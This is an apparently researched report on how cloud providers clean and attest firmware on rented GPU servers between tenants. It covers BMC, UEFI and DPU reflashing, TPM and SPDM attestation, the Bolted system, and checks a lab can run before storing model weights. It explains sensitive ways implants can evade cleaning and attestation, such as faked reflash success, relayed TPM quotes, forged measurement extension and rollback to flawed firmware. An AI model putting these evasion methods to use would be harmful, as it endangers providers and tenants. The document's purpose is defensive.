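Parts of the cleanup also depend on firmware that nobody has cleaned. The drives' firmware carries out the erasure. Scout passes the memory check if a UEFI setting is 1, but the UEFI firmware does the overwriting at a later restart, and an altered version could skip it. On Dell servers with a BOSS card, a small storage card for the operating system, NICo turns off the BMC's lockdown before resetting the card and turns lockdown back on afterwards. Scout runs while lockdown is off, on top of the old UEFI firmware, so an implant in that firmware might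 be able to use channels that lockdown normally blocks.

### Why matching version numbers isn't enough

A provider can compare version numbers with an approved list, install new firmware only where the number is wrong, or rewrite every image regardless of its version. The Cloudborne test used an altered copy of the newest BMC firmware, so the BMC presumably still reported version 3.72. A version check would have passed it, and a tool that replaces only outdated firmware would have left it in place. Rewriting every image should have removed it.

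According to NVIDIA's *Firmware Updates*, NICo's updater selects components to update by comparing the version each one reports with the site's baseline. Automatic updates of host firmware, which includes the BMC and UEFI firmware, are off by default. NICo does update a DPU's network firmware by default when it reprovisions the DPU, but here too it uses a list of accepted versions to decide when that is necessary.

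Crusoe, a GPU cloud, takes a similar approach. According to *From the rack to ready* (Akesson and Panchasara, 2026), its provisioning software skips any component that already has the approved version, so staff can safely repeat a run that failed halfway. A run that updates everything takes about 78 minutes, while the median run that finds every version correct takes under 20.

Rewriting everything would therefore take Crusoe about an extra hour per server. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, that hour is worth $32 on an eight-GPU server, compared with about $23,000 for a month. A provider can also clean many servers at once. Crusoe's software runs hundreds of jobs in parallel, and in one deployment it brought 730 of 741 servers into service on the first attempt. The company blamed hardware faults for the other 11.

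Failed updates are probably a bigger concern than time. Crusoe's previous software, MAAS, succeeded on only about 30 percent of attempts, and an interrupted write can leave a component unable to start. The type of flash chip that usually holds UEFI and BMC firmware typically tolerates around 100,000 erasures, so wearing one out at one erasure a day would take more than 250 years.

### Who carries out the write

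Reflashing has a more basic weakness when a component's old firmware handles its own replacement. An implant in that firmware can discard the new image and report success, much as iLOBleed faked firmware upgrades. In *Securing physical hosts in hostile environments*, Miller (2020) asked users of Ironic, OpenStack's open-source software for managing bare-metal servers, how they cleaned their machines. One of them, Jeremy Stanley, pointed out that a provider knows a reflash worked only because "the (possibly backdoored) firmware says it did".

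The provider can reduce this risk by sending the new image through a part that the implant doesn't control. The table's time for an external programmer is a rough guess.

| Route | What the provider has to trust | Time | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the host | The old UEFI firmware, and the old firmware of the part it is rewriting | Minutes per part, plus restarts | Automatic, once staff have written software for each model |
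| Through the BMC | The BMC, including its old firmware when it rewrites itself | Minutes per part, plus restarts | Automatic on supported models |
| Through an independent root of trust | The root-of-trust hardware, its own firmware and the supply of clean images | Oracle gives no figure | Automatic, but requires special hardware |
| With an external programmer | The programmer, the image and the technician | Half an hour or more per server | A technician at every server |

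To reflash through the host, the provider starts a temporary operating system and runs the manufacturers' update tools. Crusoe does this for network cards, DPUs and drives. In the Ironic discussion, Julia Kreger (2020) wrote that a number of operators had publicly said they reflashed this way at every cleaning. Each operator needed custom software to match its hardware and firmware versions, which Miller called labour-intensive. Crusoe describes its temporary system as "known-good", which may be true of the software, but the server's existing UEFI firmware loads it, and Crusoe doesn't update that firmware until afterwards.

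Miller raised another problem with this route. If a component accepts an older firmware version that doesn't check signatures, a tenant can install that version and then any other firmware. If the provider later checks for a valid signature, the tenant's own code would be running the check on itself.

The BMC is a better route for updating UEFI firmware, because on many servers it can write to the UEFI flash chip while the main processors are off. It is no better for updating the BMC itself, because when a provider sends a BMC update through Redfish, the old BMC firmware receives the new image and writes it. Crusoe updates the BMC first, then the UEFI firmware and the GPU baseboard, all through Redfish. That order is sensible if the BMC update succeeds, but an implant that survives it could interfere with the later updates.

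Oracle avoids this problem with a separate root-of-trust card. Carne explains that the card gets a BMC image from Oracle's control system, verifies it, wipes the BMC's storage by sending electrical signals to the BMC's pins, and then writes the new image. The old BMC firmware takes no part in this process, so an implant in it cannot fake the result. Once the BMC is clean, it rewrites the UEFI flash, and the main processors start only after that.

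Oracle cleans the network cards, drives and GPUs last. The card can force some components into a bootstrap mode that runs code from read-only memory, but Oracle also uses the manufacturers' own tools, which may depend on a component's old firmware. This order also temporarily exposes the clean BMC to any altered network card, which Carne doesn't discuss. After the cleaning, the card sends physical signals that disconnect or lock parts of the server.

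Oracle had considered Secure Boot or measured boot instead. It decided against them because they depend mainly on UEFI code, which is complex and has had many security flaws, and because they would have left more work to customers.

The evidence for Oracle's method is stronger than a success message from the component. Oracle's engineers used a logic analyser to record the signals inside a server and confirmed that the card sent some of the most important commands, such as "chip erase". However, Oracle did this testing itself, and recording the commands the card sent is not quite the same as reading back every chip.

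A technician can rewrite a flash chip without relying on the host or the BMC by connecting an external programmer to the chip, writing the image and reading it back to check it. This is probably the most reliable way to clean a single UEFI or BMC chip, and it makes sense for a server that the provider already suspects. It is impractical for routine use because 128 servers would take 64 hours at half an hour each, and the technician would still have to deal with GPUs and drives, whose firmware is often much harder to reach from outside.

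### Settings that a rewrite can miss

Reflashing may leave a tenant's settings in place, including a saved BMC configuration that runs code. Update tools often preserve settings because the same chip may also hold the server's serial number, network addresses or licences. According to NVIDIA's firmware guide, NICo uses the vendor's options for preserving settings when it updates BMC and UEFI firmware on Supermicro servers. The guide doesn't specify which settings survive.

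In 2019, The Register summarised Eclypsium's advice as scrubbing every byte of writable storage, which would cover settings as well as code. A less thorough option is to restore the factory defaults and then apply the provider's own configuration. Correcting only the settings on a list is riskier, since any setting missing from the list stays as the tenant left it. Crusoe's software, for example, checks UEFI settings against a file for each server model and changes only those that differ.

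Restoring defaults can undo the provider's own protections. It may reopen the in-band channel or bring back a factory password, so the provider has to lock the server again before renting it out. NICo's checklist for returning a server to the pool includes lockdown, UEFI settings and the TPM. It has no entry for BMC accounts, passwords or logs, even though IBM had missed the passwords and logs in the Cloudborne test.

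### Recovering a BlueField DPU

DPUs need their own cleaning procedure because they run a separate operating system. NVIDIA's *Bare-metal Reprovisioning* describes one for the BlueField-3. The DPU's BMC stores golden images, which are trusted copies of the DPU's UEFI firmware and network firmware. NVIDIA supports the procedure only when the card is set up as a DPU, so a provider that has set it up as a plain network card needs another method.

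An administrator starts the recovery with a command on the DPU's BMC. The BMC resets the DPU and sends it the two golden images through the RShim channel. The DPU then boots from the network and installs its current operating system and firmware, and a final reset activates the new network firmware. By default, the BMC allows 15 minutes for the golden images and an hour for the network stage.

This procedure doesn't rely on the DPU's old operating system, so it should remove an implant there. It can't be relied on to remove an implant in the DPU's BMC, because that BMC stores the golden images and runs the recovery. The provider would have to clean the BMC first by another method.

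A provider can replace the golden images in one to three minutes, but here too the BMC skips the replacement if the new image has the same version as the stored one, unless the administrator forces it. For network firmware, the BMC reads the version from the file name. A provider that suspects tampering should therefore force the update. It can also request the image's SHA-256 hash from the BMC, which would change if anyone altered the image, though the reported hash is only as reliable as the BMC.

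NVIDIA's method of confirming success does not provide strong evidence, because it relies on a log that software on the DPU can write to. The BMC waits for log messages reporting that the firmware update is done, the installation is finished and Linux is running. NVIDIA's own example of how to add an entry to that log writes the message "Linux up".

### What Ironic's users couldn't reset remotely

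Miller wanted to use Ironic for a public cloud but had found no proper way to return a server to its factory settings. Resetting the BMC and UEFI configuration typically meant connecting two pins on the server's board with a jumper and then cutting the power completely, because turning the server off through the BMC wasn't enough. Every reset therefore required someone in the data centre.

Supermicro's blade servers shared a chassis that sent reset commands over the network to each server's BMC, so a tenant could block a remote reset by changing the BMC's address. Kreger recalled that fully resetting a Supermicro BMC required using a jumper, cutting the power, resetting the password with a tool in the operating system and restoring the address in the UEFI screens.

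These accounts are six years old and may not describe current models. NICo, for instance, now changes many settings through Redfish. But Redfish still works only if the BMC is reachable and carries out its commands, and a provider can't count on that after a hostile tenant has had access.

The participants suggested several workarounds. Stanley proposed wiring the jumpers of many servers to a central point and switching them remotely with cheap circuits. Miller would have preferred servers that loaded their firmware from a trusted external source at every boot, which would leave little to clean. Jay Faulkner, who had worked on the problem in a previous job, said the main tools had been extensive testing and good relations with manufacturers, who listen mostly to large buyers.

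Stanley also described a cheaper policy from a related project that was developing ways to detect altered firmware. The organisations involved expected tampering to be very rare, so they planned to do without automatic recovery and charge the customer for manual repairs or for the hardware. This could work for damage the provider notices, but it offers no protection against an implant that detection misses.

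OpenStack's *Security Overview* says that Ironic erases local disks by default but doesn't reset UEFI settings or reflash firmware, and that it has no built-in code for checking firmware integrity. OpenStack encourages operators to write their own cleaning steps and, ideally, to arrange protections with the manufacturer beforehand, such as signed firmware and a closed in-band channel to the BMC. A provider that runs Ironic with its default settings would therefore pass on whatever firmware the last tenant left.

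### What NIST SP 800-193 asks for

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193), from the US standards agency NIST, explains how to build servers that are easier to protect and recover. NIST published a draft in 2017 and the final version in 2018. The document is mainly for manufacturers of computers and components, but NIST also meant it to help buyers choose equipment.

AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience* summarises the requirements. They all depend on a root of trust and apply to management controllers, drives, network controllers and GPUs as well as UEFI firmware.

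- Protection means preventing unauthorised changes to firmware and to critical data, which includes important settings. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* gives the cryptographic authentication of updates as an example.
- Detection means finding an unauthorised change before the component runs the altered code.
- Recovery means restoring the firmware and critical data after such a change.

A manufacturer can meet only some of the requirements in SP 800-193 and still use one of the standard's labels. A "protected" server has a root of trust and meets the protection requirements, but it may not recover fully. A "recoverable" server can detect and repair changes but doesn't have to meet all the protection requirements. Only a "resilient" server meets all the requirements, and every critical device in it must meet them too. A lab told that a server follows SP 800-193 should therefore ask which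 label applies and to which components.

A resilient server may not remove one tenant's changes before the next tenant arrives. The standard covers unauthorised changes, but a tenant with root access can make some changes that the server treats as authorised, such as installing an older signed firmware version or altering the boot order. The provider still has to decide when to restore the approved firmware and settings.

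A recoverable design makes that easier because the provider can restore the firmware without relying on the damaged copy. Oracle's card and the BlueField recovery are both examples, although neither company's account establishes that the whole server qualifies as resilient.

### What providers say they do

Few providers publish their reclamation procedures in detail, and some may do more than they disclose. Eclypsium, for example, advertises a case study about securing servers between tenants at an unnamed GPU cloud. The lack of a public statement is therefore weak evidence about what a provider does, but it gives customers nothing to rely on.

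Oracle makes the clearest commitment. Its *Secure Compute* says that the company wipes and reinstalls firmware whenever it provisions a new server or moves one between tenants, whatever the instance type. The root-of-trust hardware confirms that the process finished. Carne adds that the wipe starts as soon as a customer finishes with a server, and that new hardware goes through it on arrival. These claims all come from Oracle, and there is no well-known independent test of them.

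IBM still rents single-tenant servers by the hour or month, according to its *Bare Metal Servers for Classic*. In 2019 it promised to reflash BMCs between customers, but no well-known later statement confirms that promise or extends it to UEFI firmware, network cards, drives or GPUs.

CoreWeave's *Day 1*, a detailed account of how the company prepares servers, describes a stage called Zap that upgrades the firmware of the GPUs, BMC, UEFI and other parts in one to two hours. An observation period and 24 hours of tests follow. A server that develops a fault in service goes through preparation again before another customer can use it. *Day 1* doesn't cover what happens to a healthy server between customers, or whether Zap rewrites firmware that is already the right version.

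CoreWeave's public commitment is narrower for customers who don't use its managed Kubernetes software. *Node lifecycle* says that Zap is available for their servers "at first delivery" and that it doesn't upgrade InfiniBand adapters. "First delivery" could mean the first time each customer receives the server or only the first time the server enters service. If it means the latter, the commitment doesn't cover later tenants. CoreWeave's security architecture page, last updated in July 2026, doesn't mention reclamation or firmware cleaning.

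Lambda, another GPU cloud, says in its *Security posture* that it wipes every drive in a Private Cloud cluster to the "purge" level of NIST's standard for erasing storage when the contract ends. That commitment doesn't cover firmware on the BMC or other components. Firmware matters on these servers because, according to Lambda, some of its largest customers, including frontier labs, choose bare metal partly for direct control over firmware.

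Crusoe's procedure covers many components, from the BMC to the drives, but it would miss a modified firmware image that reports the approved version. Akesson and Panchasara include drive erasure in the range of steps that the software skips when all firmware is current. This may be a mistake, since they also say that Crusoe installs the operating system on a freshly erased disk, but a customer should ask whether Crusoe always erases the drives between tenants.

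The risk at Crusoe is lower in one respect, because its customers get virtual machines. A customer would normally have to escape from the virtual machine, or control a device passed through to it, before changing the server's firmware. *Healthy by design* (Akesson and Volta, 2026) describes up to 30 further tests that Crusoe runs before customers can use a server. One checks that firmware is configured correctly, but the tests run inside virtual machines and look for faults that would slow or interrupt a customer's work. An implant that didn't affect performance would probably pass them all.

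## Attesting firmware to the provider and to the tenant

After cleaning a server, a provider still needs to know whether the right firmware is on it, and a success message from the old firmware is poor evidence. Attestation is stronger evidence because separate hardware signs the report and someone else checks it. The TPM signs reports on the code that the main processor runs at start-up. GPUs, network cards and management controllers need their own roots of trust.

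### How measured boot works

A TPM records the boot code in a set of platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software can't write a value of its choice to a PCR. It can only "extend" the register, which combines the old value with a hash of the next component:

new = H(old || H(component))

Here H is a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length value, and || joins two values end to end. Each stage of the boot extends a register with the next stage before running it. For example, the UEFI firmware does this for the boot loader, and the boot loader does it for the kernel, the core of the operating system. The registers return to fixed starting values when the server restarts.

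A toy example with small numbers illustrates the effect. H squares its input and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997, and a single number represents each component. The approved UEFI image is 200, and the altered image is 201, which differs from 200 by one bit in binary.

| Component | Its hash | Register with approved UEFI | Register with altered UEFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 000 | 000 |
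| UEFI firmware | 120 if approved, 521 if altered | 442 | 257 |
| Boot loader (300) | 270 | 878 | 939 |
| Kernel (400) | 480 | 174 | 915 |

In the approved column, the TPM joins 442 and 270 to make 442270, which hashes to 878. The boot loader and kernel are the same in both runs, but the register ends at 915 instead of 174. An attacker could easily find a fake component that brings this toy register back to 174, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with a real hash function. Real functions also scramble their input far more thoroughly. The computer codes for "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit, but their SHA-256 hashes begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3.

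### From a signed quote to a decision

The verifier, the person or program that checks the registers, first sends the server a fresh random number, or nonce. The TPM signs the nonce together with the register values, using a private key that never leaves the chip, to produce a quote. An attacker who saved a good quote before altering the firmware can't reuse it, because it contains the wrong nonce. A certificate from the TPM's manufacturer lets the verifier confirm that a genuine TPM holds the key.

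The verifier then compares the registers with reference values, and a large fleet can have many valid ones. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, a 2026 blog post, gives the example of a fleet with three firmware versions, two boot loaders, four kernels and three start-up file systems. One hardware model then has 72 valid combinations, and five models have 360. The register values also depend on the order in which drivers load, which on some servers changes from one boot to the next.

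Many verifiers therefore work from the event log, a list of everything the server measured, and recalculate the chain from its hashes. If the result matches the value the TPM signed, nobody has changed, removed or reordered those hashes. The verifier can then judge each event separately, so an approved firmware update changes one entry instead of making the whole comparison useless. However, the chain doesn't cover the descriptions beside the hashes, so an attacker can change them.

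A match shows only that the server ran the approved image. The network-boot flaw that became public in October 2026 had been in genuine UEFI firmware for 18 years, and Moore found his BMC flaws in the vendors' own images. Servers running those images would have matched correct reference values. Attestation that covered the BMC would have caught the harmless flipped bit in the Cloudborne test, but not a serious flaw that the manufacturer shipped.

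### SPDM for the other components

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) lets a component prove its identity and report its firmware measurements. The component holds a private key and a certificate chain that leads back to its manufacturer. The verifier reads the certificates, sends a nonce and asks for measurements. The component returns hashes of its firmware, signed with its private key.

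NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes how to attest a BlueField DPU. An administrator logs in to the DPU's BMC, which offers one report on the DPU's Arm processor and network firmware and another on the BMC itself. The administrator sends a 32-byte nonce, waits for the BMC to collect the measurements and downloads the signed result. The DPU's identity does not depend on its installed operating system. According to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*, the company puts a certificate in write-protected memory at the factory, and the DPU creates a new signing key from its root of trust at each boot.

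The BMC often only relays other components' attestation reports. In NVIDIA's servers, it gathers SPDM reports over the internal management bus but doesn't hold the other components' keys. A compromised BMC could therefore withhold a network card's report but couldn't forge one.

Support varies by component, and so does access.

| Component | Where NVIDIA documents attestation | Who publishes reference values | Who can normally query it |
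|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Recent data-centre models, including the H100 and B200, in a confidential-computing set-up | NVIDIA | The tenant, from the host |
| Network card | ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 | NVIDIA | The provider, through the BMC |
| DPU | BlueField-3 | NVIDIA | The provider, through the DPU's BMC |
| BMC | The switch trays of GB200 racks | NVIDIA, for those trays | The provider, with a BMC login |

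NVIDIA's instructions for GPU attestation cover GPUs attached to a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts, but not GPUs in an ordinary bare-metal system. NVIDIA added SPDM to the ConnectX-7 network card so that the BMC could attest the card. BlueField-3 support is fairly new. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* listed it as coming in a future release, so a provider with old DPU firmware may not have it.

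The evidence is thinnest for the BMC. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* covers the trays that connect GPUs in a GB200 rack. On each tray, external root-of-trust chips report on the BMC, the UEFI firmware, a programmable logic chip and the switches. Each of these parts stores its firmware on two flash chips, and the root of trust measures both, so an implant in the backup copy should also show up. The DGX B300 also has a root-of-trust chip for its BMC, so similar reports may be possible, but NVIDIA does not appear to publish an equivalent guide for the host BMC of an eight-GPU server.

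Anyone can download NVIDIA's reference values from a public service. A wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, explains the entry for one version of the ConnectX-7's firmware. The entry contains a configuration number and four SHA-512 hashes, and NVIDIA has signed the file. NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* says the service also covers the ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3.

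Some measurements have no reference value. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* explains that the files for its switch trays leave out serial numbers and unused entries, and tells verifiers to ignore those measurements. A comparison can also fail without an attack. NVIDIA warns that permanently repairing faulty memory on a Hopper GPU can make attestation fail with older drivers.

The tenant has to trust NVIDIA a great deal for all these parts. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the company vouches for its own networking devices and also supplies the reference values used to check them. Anyone who could sign firmware and reference files as NVIDIA could pass every check.

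### Bolted and the tenant's own verifier

In 2019, bare-metal cloud providers did not share attestation results with tenants, if they used attestation at all. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) describes Bolted, a system that sends the evidence to the tenant. Bolted is designed for tenants who suspect that a previous customer or a rogue employee of the provider has altered the firmware. These tenants trust the provider only to protect the hardware physically and keep it available.

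In Bolted, the provider only has to run an isolation service, which assigns servers and configures the network switches. This service has only about 3,000 lines of code, which makes it easier for outsiders to inspect. The tenant can run everything else. A provisioning service supplies the operating system from network storage, so a server keeps no tenant data on its own drives. Keylime, an open-source attestation system, compares TPM quotes with the tenant's list of approved measurements.

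Where the hardware allows it, Bolted also replaces much of the UEFI firmware with LinuxBoot, a small boot system based on Linux. Anyone who compiles LinuxBoot from the same source code gets an identical image, so the tenant can read the code, build it and calculate the reference value without asking the provider. LinuxBoot also wipes the server's memory before it starts an operating system.

A server has to pass through a quarantine, or "airlock", before it joins the tenant's other machines:

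1. The tenant requests a server, and the isolation service puts it on an airlock network. There it can reach the provisioning and attestation services but no other server, so a compromised machine can't infect others that are waiting.
2. The server starts LinuxBoot from its flash chip or downloads it, then downloads Keylime's agent. Each stage measures the next.
3. The agent sends a TPM quote to the tenant's verifier, which can be outside the provider's cloud.
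4. If the quote matches, the tenant moves the server to its own network, and Keylime delivers the kernel and the keys for encrypted storage and traffic. If it doesn't match, the server goes to a pool of rejected machines, cut off from the rest of the cloud.

Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues chose attestation over a signature check because attestation lets the tenant see which firmware version the server is running and reject an outdated one.

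The tenant still depends on the provider for some reference values. LinuxBoot keeps the server maker's earliest boot code and a signed module from Intel, and some servers can't run LinuxBoot from flash. For code the tenant can't build, the provider measures a server once and publishes the result. Bolted's design assumes that no single employee can both alter the firmware and change the published values.

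### What Bolted cost to run

The researchers measured how long it took to prepare one Dell R630 server with two processors and no GPUs. The last figure in the table follows from their statement that Bolted was 1.6 times as fast as Foreman, a common provisioning tool.

| Set-up | Time |
|---|---|
| LinuxBoot without attestation | Under 3 minutes |
| LinuxBoot with attestation | Under 4 minutes |
| UEFI firmware with attestation, disk encryption and network encryption | About 7 minutes |
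| Foreman, without attestation | About 11 minutes |

Attestation added about 25 percent to the provisioning time. Mosayyebzadeh, Ravago and colleagues (2019), in *A Secure Cloud with Minimal Provider Trust*, report a similar result for an early prototype with ordinary UEFI firmware, where provisioning took just over five minutes with attestation and just under four without. At the $4 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, an extra minute on an eight-GPU server would cost about 50 cents.

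The time per server stayed fairly constant when up to eight servers started at once but rose substantially at 16. One cause was that the prototype supported only one airlock, so servers had to go through it one at a time. The result is also less certain than the single-server times, because those 16 machines had no TPM and used a simulated one, including its delays. A GPU cloud would need many airlocks to hand over hundreds of servers together.

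Keylime can also keep checking a server during the lease. Linux records a hash of each program and important file as it loads them, and the agent regularly sends these hashes to the verifier. This caused no noticeable slowdown when the researchers compiled the Linux kernel, a task that runs many programs and reads many files. When they ran an unapproved script, Keylime detected it in under a second, and the other servers cut off the machine's encrypted connections within about three seconds.

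Encryption added much more overhead. A tenant who doesn't trust the provider's network has to encrypt all traffic between servers, and the slowdown depended on how much the servers communicated. Encryption added about 18 percent to the running time of a calculation with little communication and about 200 percent to one with a great deal. Sorting 260 gigabytes of data with both disk and network encryption took about 30 percent longer. Training a large model across many servers also involves heavy communication, so encryption could slow it considerably unless the network cards did the encryption. A tenant who trusts the provider's network can use attestation and avoid this slowdown.

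Bolted covers only firmware that the main processor runs, which is its most important limit. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues state that it does not address implants in the BMC, the Intel Management Engine (a separate controller in Intel systems), GPUs, network cards or drives. Encryption limits what an altered network card or drive can read, but it doesn't stop an implant from attacking the server in other ways. The Cloudborne researchers changed only BMC firmware, so Bolted would presumably have accepted their server. At the time, these parts had no standard, working way to attest their firmware to an outsider, but SPDM now provides one for some of them.

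### NICo's measured-boot check

NICo's check reports to the provider. According to NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation*, it runs when a server first joins a site and again when a tenant releases it, if the operator has turned it on. The server boots into the discovery image, where the Scout program sends the TPM's certificate to NICo. An operator must already have installed the manufacturer's certificate by hand so that NICo can tell whether the TPM is genuine. NICo then sends a challenge, which Scout needs the TPM's help to solve, and Scout returns the answer with the PCR values.

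If the values match, NICo gives Scout the credentials it needs to continue. If they don't, Scout retries every minute "for the next ten years", and the server stays out of the pool unless an operator intervenes.

NICo treats a server as clean when it first arrives and compares later boots with the measurements taken then, an approach NVIDIA describes as "trust on first use". It doesn't get reference values from manufacturers, so a provider that adopted NICo after renting out its servers for years could record an implant as normal. The risk is smaller if the provider has many identical machines, because NICo shares reference values among servers with the same maker, model and UEFI version. An altered server's measurements would then differ from those of a clean server approved earlier, and the provider could find the implant if it investigated the mismatch instead of approving it too.

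In NVIDIA's example from a Dell server, PCR 0 covers the UEFI firmware, PCR 1 covers settings such as the boot order, PCR 2 covers 29 drivers, PCR 4 covers programs that run during the boot, and PCR 7 covers Secure Boot. Secure Boot was off on that server, and so was a protection against devices that access memory directly. If an operator had approved those measurements as the reference, NICo would have treated the weak settings as correct from then on.

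Permissive mode removes most of the check's value. In this mode NICo automatically approves the measurements from every machine, so altered firmware passes and its measurements become valid reference values. NVIDIA suggests such a command for new sites where every machine fails at first, and describes the result as "accept anything" attestation. The command records only PCRs 0, 3, 5 and 6. On the Dell server, PCRs 3 and 6 contained only a marker, so the saved reference would have left out the boot order, the drivers and the Secure Boot settings.

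NVIDIA advises caution with this command, but operators have a reason to keep permissive mode on, because PCR values can change often and someone has to approve each legitimate change. A one-time approval for a single machine is safer because NICo goes back to enforcing the values afterwards. A provider that says it uses measured boot could be running it in permissive mode, where every server with a genuine TPM passes the check.

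The check also covers little beyond the UEFI stage. It can't include DPUs because they have no TPM, and NVIDIA says measured boot isn't suitable for monitoring other firmware. Operators see the results in NICo's web interface, but NVIDIA describes no way for the tenant to receive them.

### Who should verify the report

The provider, the tenant or an outside company can check an attestation, and each has access to different evidence.

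| Verifier | Evidence it can normally get | What the tenant has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | TPM quotes, and SPDM reports that the BMCs collect | The provider's honesty, reference values and settings |
| Tenant | TPM quotes, and GPU reports in a confidential-computing set-up | The manufacturers, and the provider's record of which TPM belongs to which server |
| Outside company | Whatever the tenant or provider sends it | The outside company, the manufacturers and the same record of TPMs |

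The provider can check the most components because it controls the BMCs. But if it tells the tenant only that a server passed, the tenant can't distinguish a strict check from a permissive one. The tenant may learn little about the provider's own code even from a signed report. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that PCR 0 and PCR 1 always hold constant values on AWS instances so that AWS can update its early boot code safely. The tenant therefore can't use them to detect a change in that code. AWS's hypervisor signs these reports, so this example involves virtual machines, but a bare-metal provider could make a similar choice.

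A tenant that checks the firmware itself is better protected against a careless or dishonest provider, but it needs expertise, a verifier and reference values for its servers. Its main disadvantage is that it can't log in to the BMC, so its checks miss the same components that Bolted's did.

A provider could solve that problem without handing over a BMC login. The tenant would choose a nonce, the provider would pass it to each component through the BMC, and the tenant would get back the signed reports and certificates. The provider could refuse or delay, but it couldn't alter a report without invalidating the signature. This would give the tenant much better evidence than a statement that the server passed. The provider would just have to build a service that forwards only these requests.

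Outside verification makes it easier for a tenant without its own specialists to check attestation evidence. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its Remote Attestation Service, the service checks a GPU's evidence against reference values and returns a signed token that other software can verify. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a confidential virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs together. Both companies are independent of the cloud provider, but NVIDIA would be checking its own products, and Intel relies on NVIDIA's reference values.

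These services don't examine a whole server. For a confidential-computing deployment, NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists a validation report from the server's manufacturer or integrator as the evidence for UEFI and BMC versions. That report can show which versions the manufacturer tested, but not what firmware is on a particular server after several tenants have used it.

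### What an attestation can miss

An attestation report can pass despite an implant if the implant is in a part that nobody measured. NVIDIA's attestation guides cover its own chips, so a tenant would need separate evidence from the makers of the drives and power supplies. A measurement can also leave out settings. NVIDIA says the BMC measurement on its switch trays covers the BMC's image, and measuring the image alone would miss code hidden in the configuration, as in Moore's tests.

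The name of a measurement can be misleading too. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that GPU attestation still passed after they loaded a modified NVIDIA driver module. This is one user's experience, but it suggests that the "driver" measurement is not simply a hash of the driver file on the host.

Code that runs before or beneath the measurement is a more basic problem. A TPM records whatever hash it receives. Keylime's *Attestation Security* points out that nothing in the TPM guarantees that the boot log is accurate, so the firmware that writes the log has to be trustworthy. An attacker who controlled the earliest firmware could extend the register with the approved hash and then run something else. To prevent this, hardware has to check or measure that first stage from outside.

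In Keylime's example, the BMC helps provide that outside protection. But on a rented server, the BMC may itself hold an implant, which on some models could change the host's memory without altering any code the TPM had measured. A clean TPM quote is therefore much more convincing when the BMC has passed its own attestation, through a root of trust that the BMC can't rewrite.

Missing reference values are a more ordinary obstacle. Unmitigated Risk found no public database of good PCR values as of April 2026. Standard formats exist for these values, but most manufacturers don't publish them, and Dell adds data to one register in an undocumented format. Organisations instead record measurements from machines they believe to be clean, as NICo does. A tenant with 128 identical servers could also look for one whose measurements differ from the rest, but this would reveal nothing if an attacker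 had altered them all in the same way.

An attacker might also relay a report from another machine. A compromised server could forward the tenant's nonce to a clean server that the attacker has rented from the same provider. The clean server's TPM would sign a genuine quote with that nonce and the approved measurements, and the compromised server would return it to the tenant. The nonce proves that the quote is new, but not which machine it came from.

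Bolted has the provider publish each TPM's public key alongside the identity of its server, so that the tenant can reject a quote from any other TPM. This works only if the provider's list is correct, and a remote tenant can't open the server to check. Reports from GPUs and network cards need a similar record, because a genuine certificate proves that NVIDIA made the part but not that the part is in the tenant's server.

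A good report can also become outdated, because a TPM quote describes how the server booted, and an attacker could exploit a flaw in the running system an hour later. Keylime's continuous checks help on the host, but they measure files when the system loads them and can miss changes made only in memory. A BMC may run for months between restarts, and if an attacker took control of its running software without changing its flash chip, a hash of the stored image would still match.

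None of these reports contains a history of earlier leases. The PCRs reset at every restart. A TPM 2.0 quote includes a count of restarts, but clearing the TPM between tenants resets it to zero. A former tenant could have installed an old BMC version with a known flaw, used the flaw to leave an implant in an unmeasured part, and restored the approved version before returning the server. The next attestation would show only the approved version.

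A provider could keep every attestation result since a server entered service and show them all to each new tenant. NICo already saves the reports it receives. But it measures servers only when they arrive and after tenants release them, so the record would have no entries from the periods when earlier tenants had root access.

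## What a renting lab can check, and in what order

A lab can collect signed measurements from the TPM and some GPUs itself, but it needs the provider's help to check the BMC, the network cards and most other parts. It should ask for that help before signing the contract, while it can still choose another provider. It should also finish its first round of checks before putting weights or keys on a server, because an implant has little to steal until they are there.

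The table grades each check by how much the lab has to rely on the provider. "Verifiable" means the lab can confirm the evidence itself, although it still has to trust the manufacturers. "Provider-attested" means the provider supplies a record about a specific server. "On trust" means the lab has only a general statement, or a report from the firmware it is trying to check.

| Stage | Check | Evidence and who produces it | What it rules out | What it leaves open | Grade |
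|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before signing | Reflashing between tenants | Procedure and records for each server, from the provider | A provider that never rewrites firmware | Parts the procedure misses; faked success messages | Provider-attested with records, otherwise on trust |
| Before signing | In-band lockdown | Settings for the exact model, from the provider | Known open channels | Earlier leases without lockdown | Provider-attested |
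| Before signing | Device history | Lease dates, repairs and old measurements, from the provider | A used server sold as new, if the record is honest | Tampering that nobody recorded | Provider-attested |
| Handover | Serial numbers | The provider's delivery list, compared with what the host reports | Missing or mixed-up parts | Altered firmware on the right part | Provider-attested |
| Handover | Firmware versions | Each component's own firmware | Honest mistakes, such as old versions | An implant that reports the approved version | On trust |
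| Handover | BMC accounts and logs | The BMC, usually through the provider | Careless cleaning | Anything an altered BMC hides | On trust |
| Handover | TPM quote | The TPM, sent to the lab's verifier | Changed UEFI and boot code | The BMC and other parts; a relayed quote | Verifiable, with reference values and a list of TPMs |
| Handover | GPU attestation | Each GPU's root of trust | Altered GPU firmware | Flaws in genuine firmware | Verifiable |
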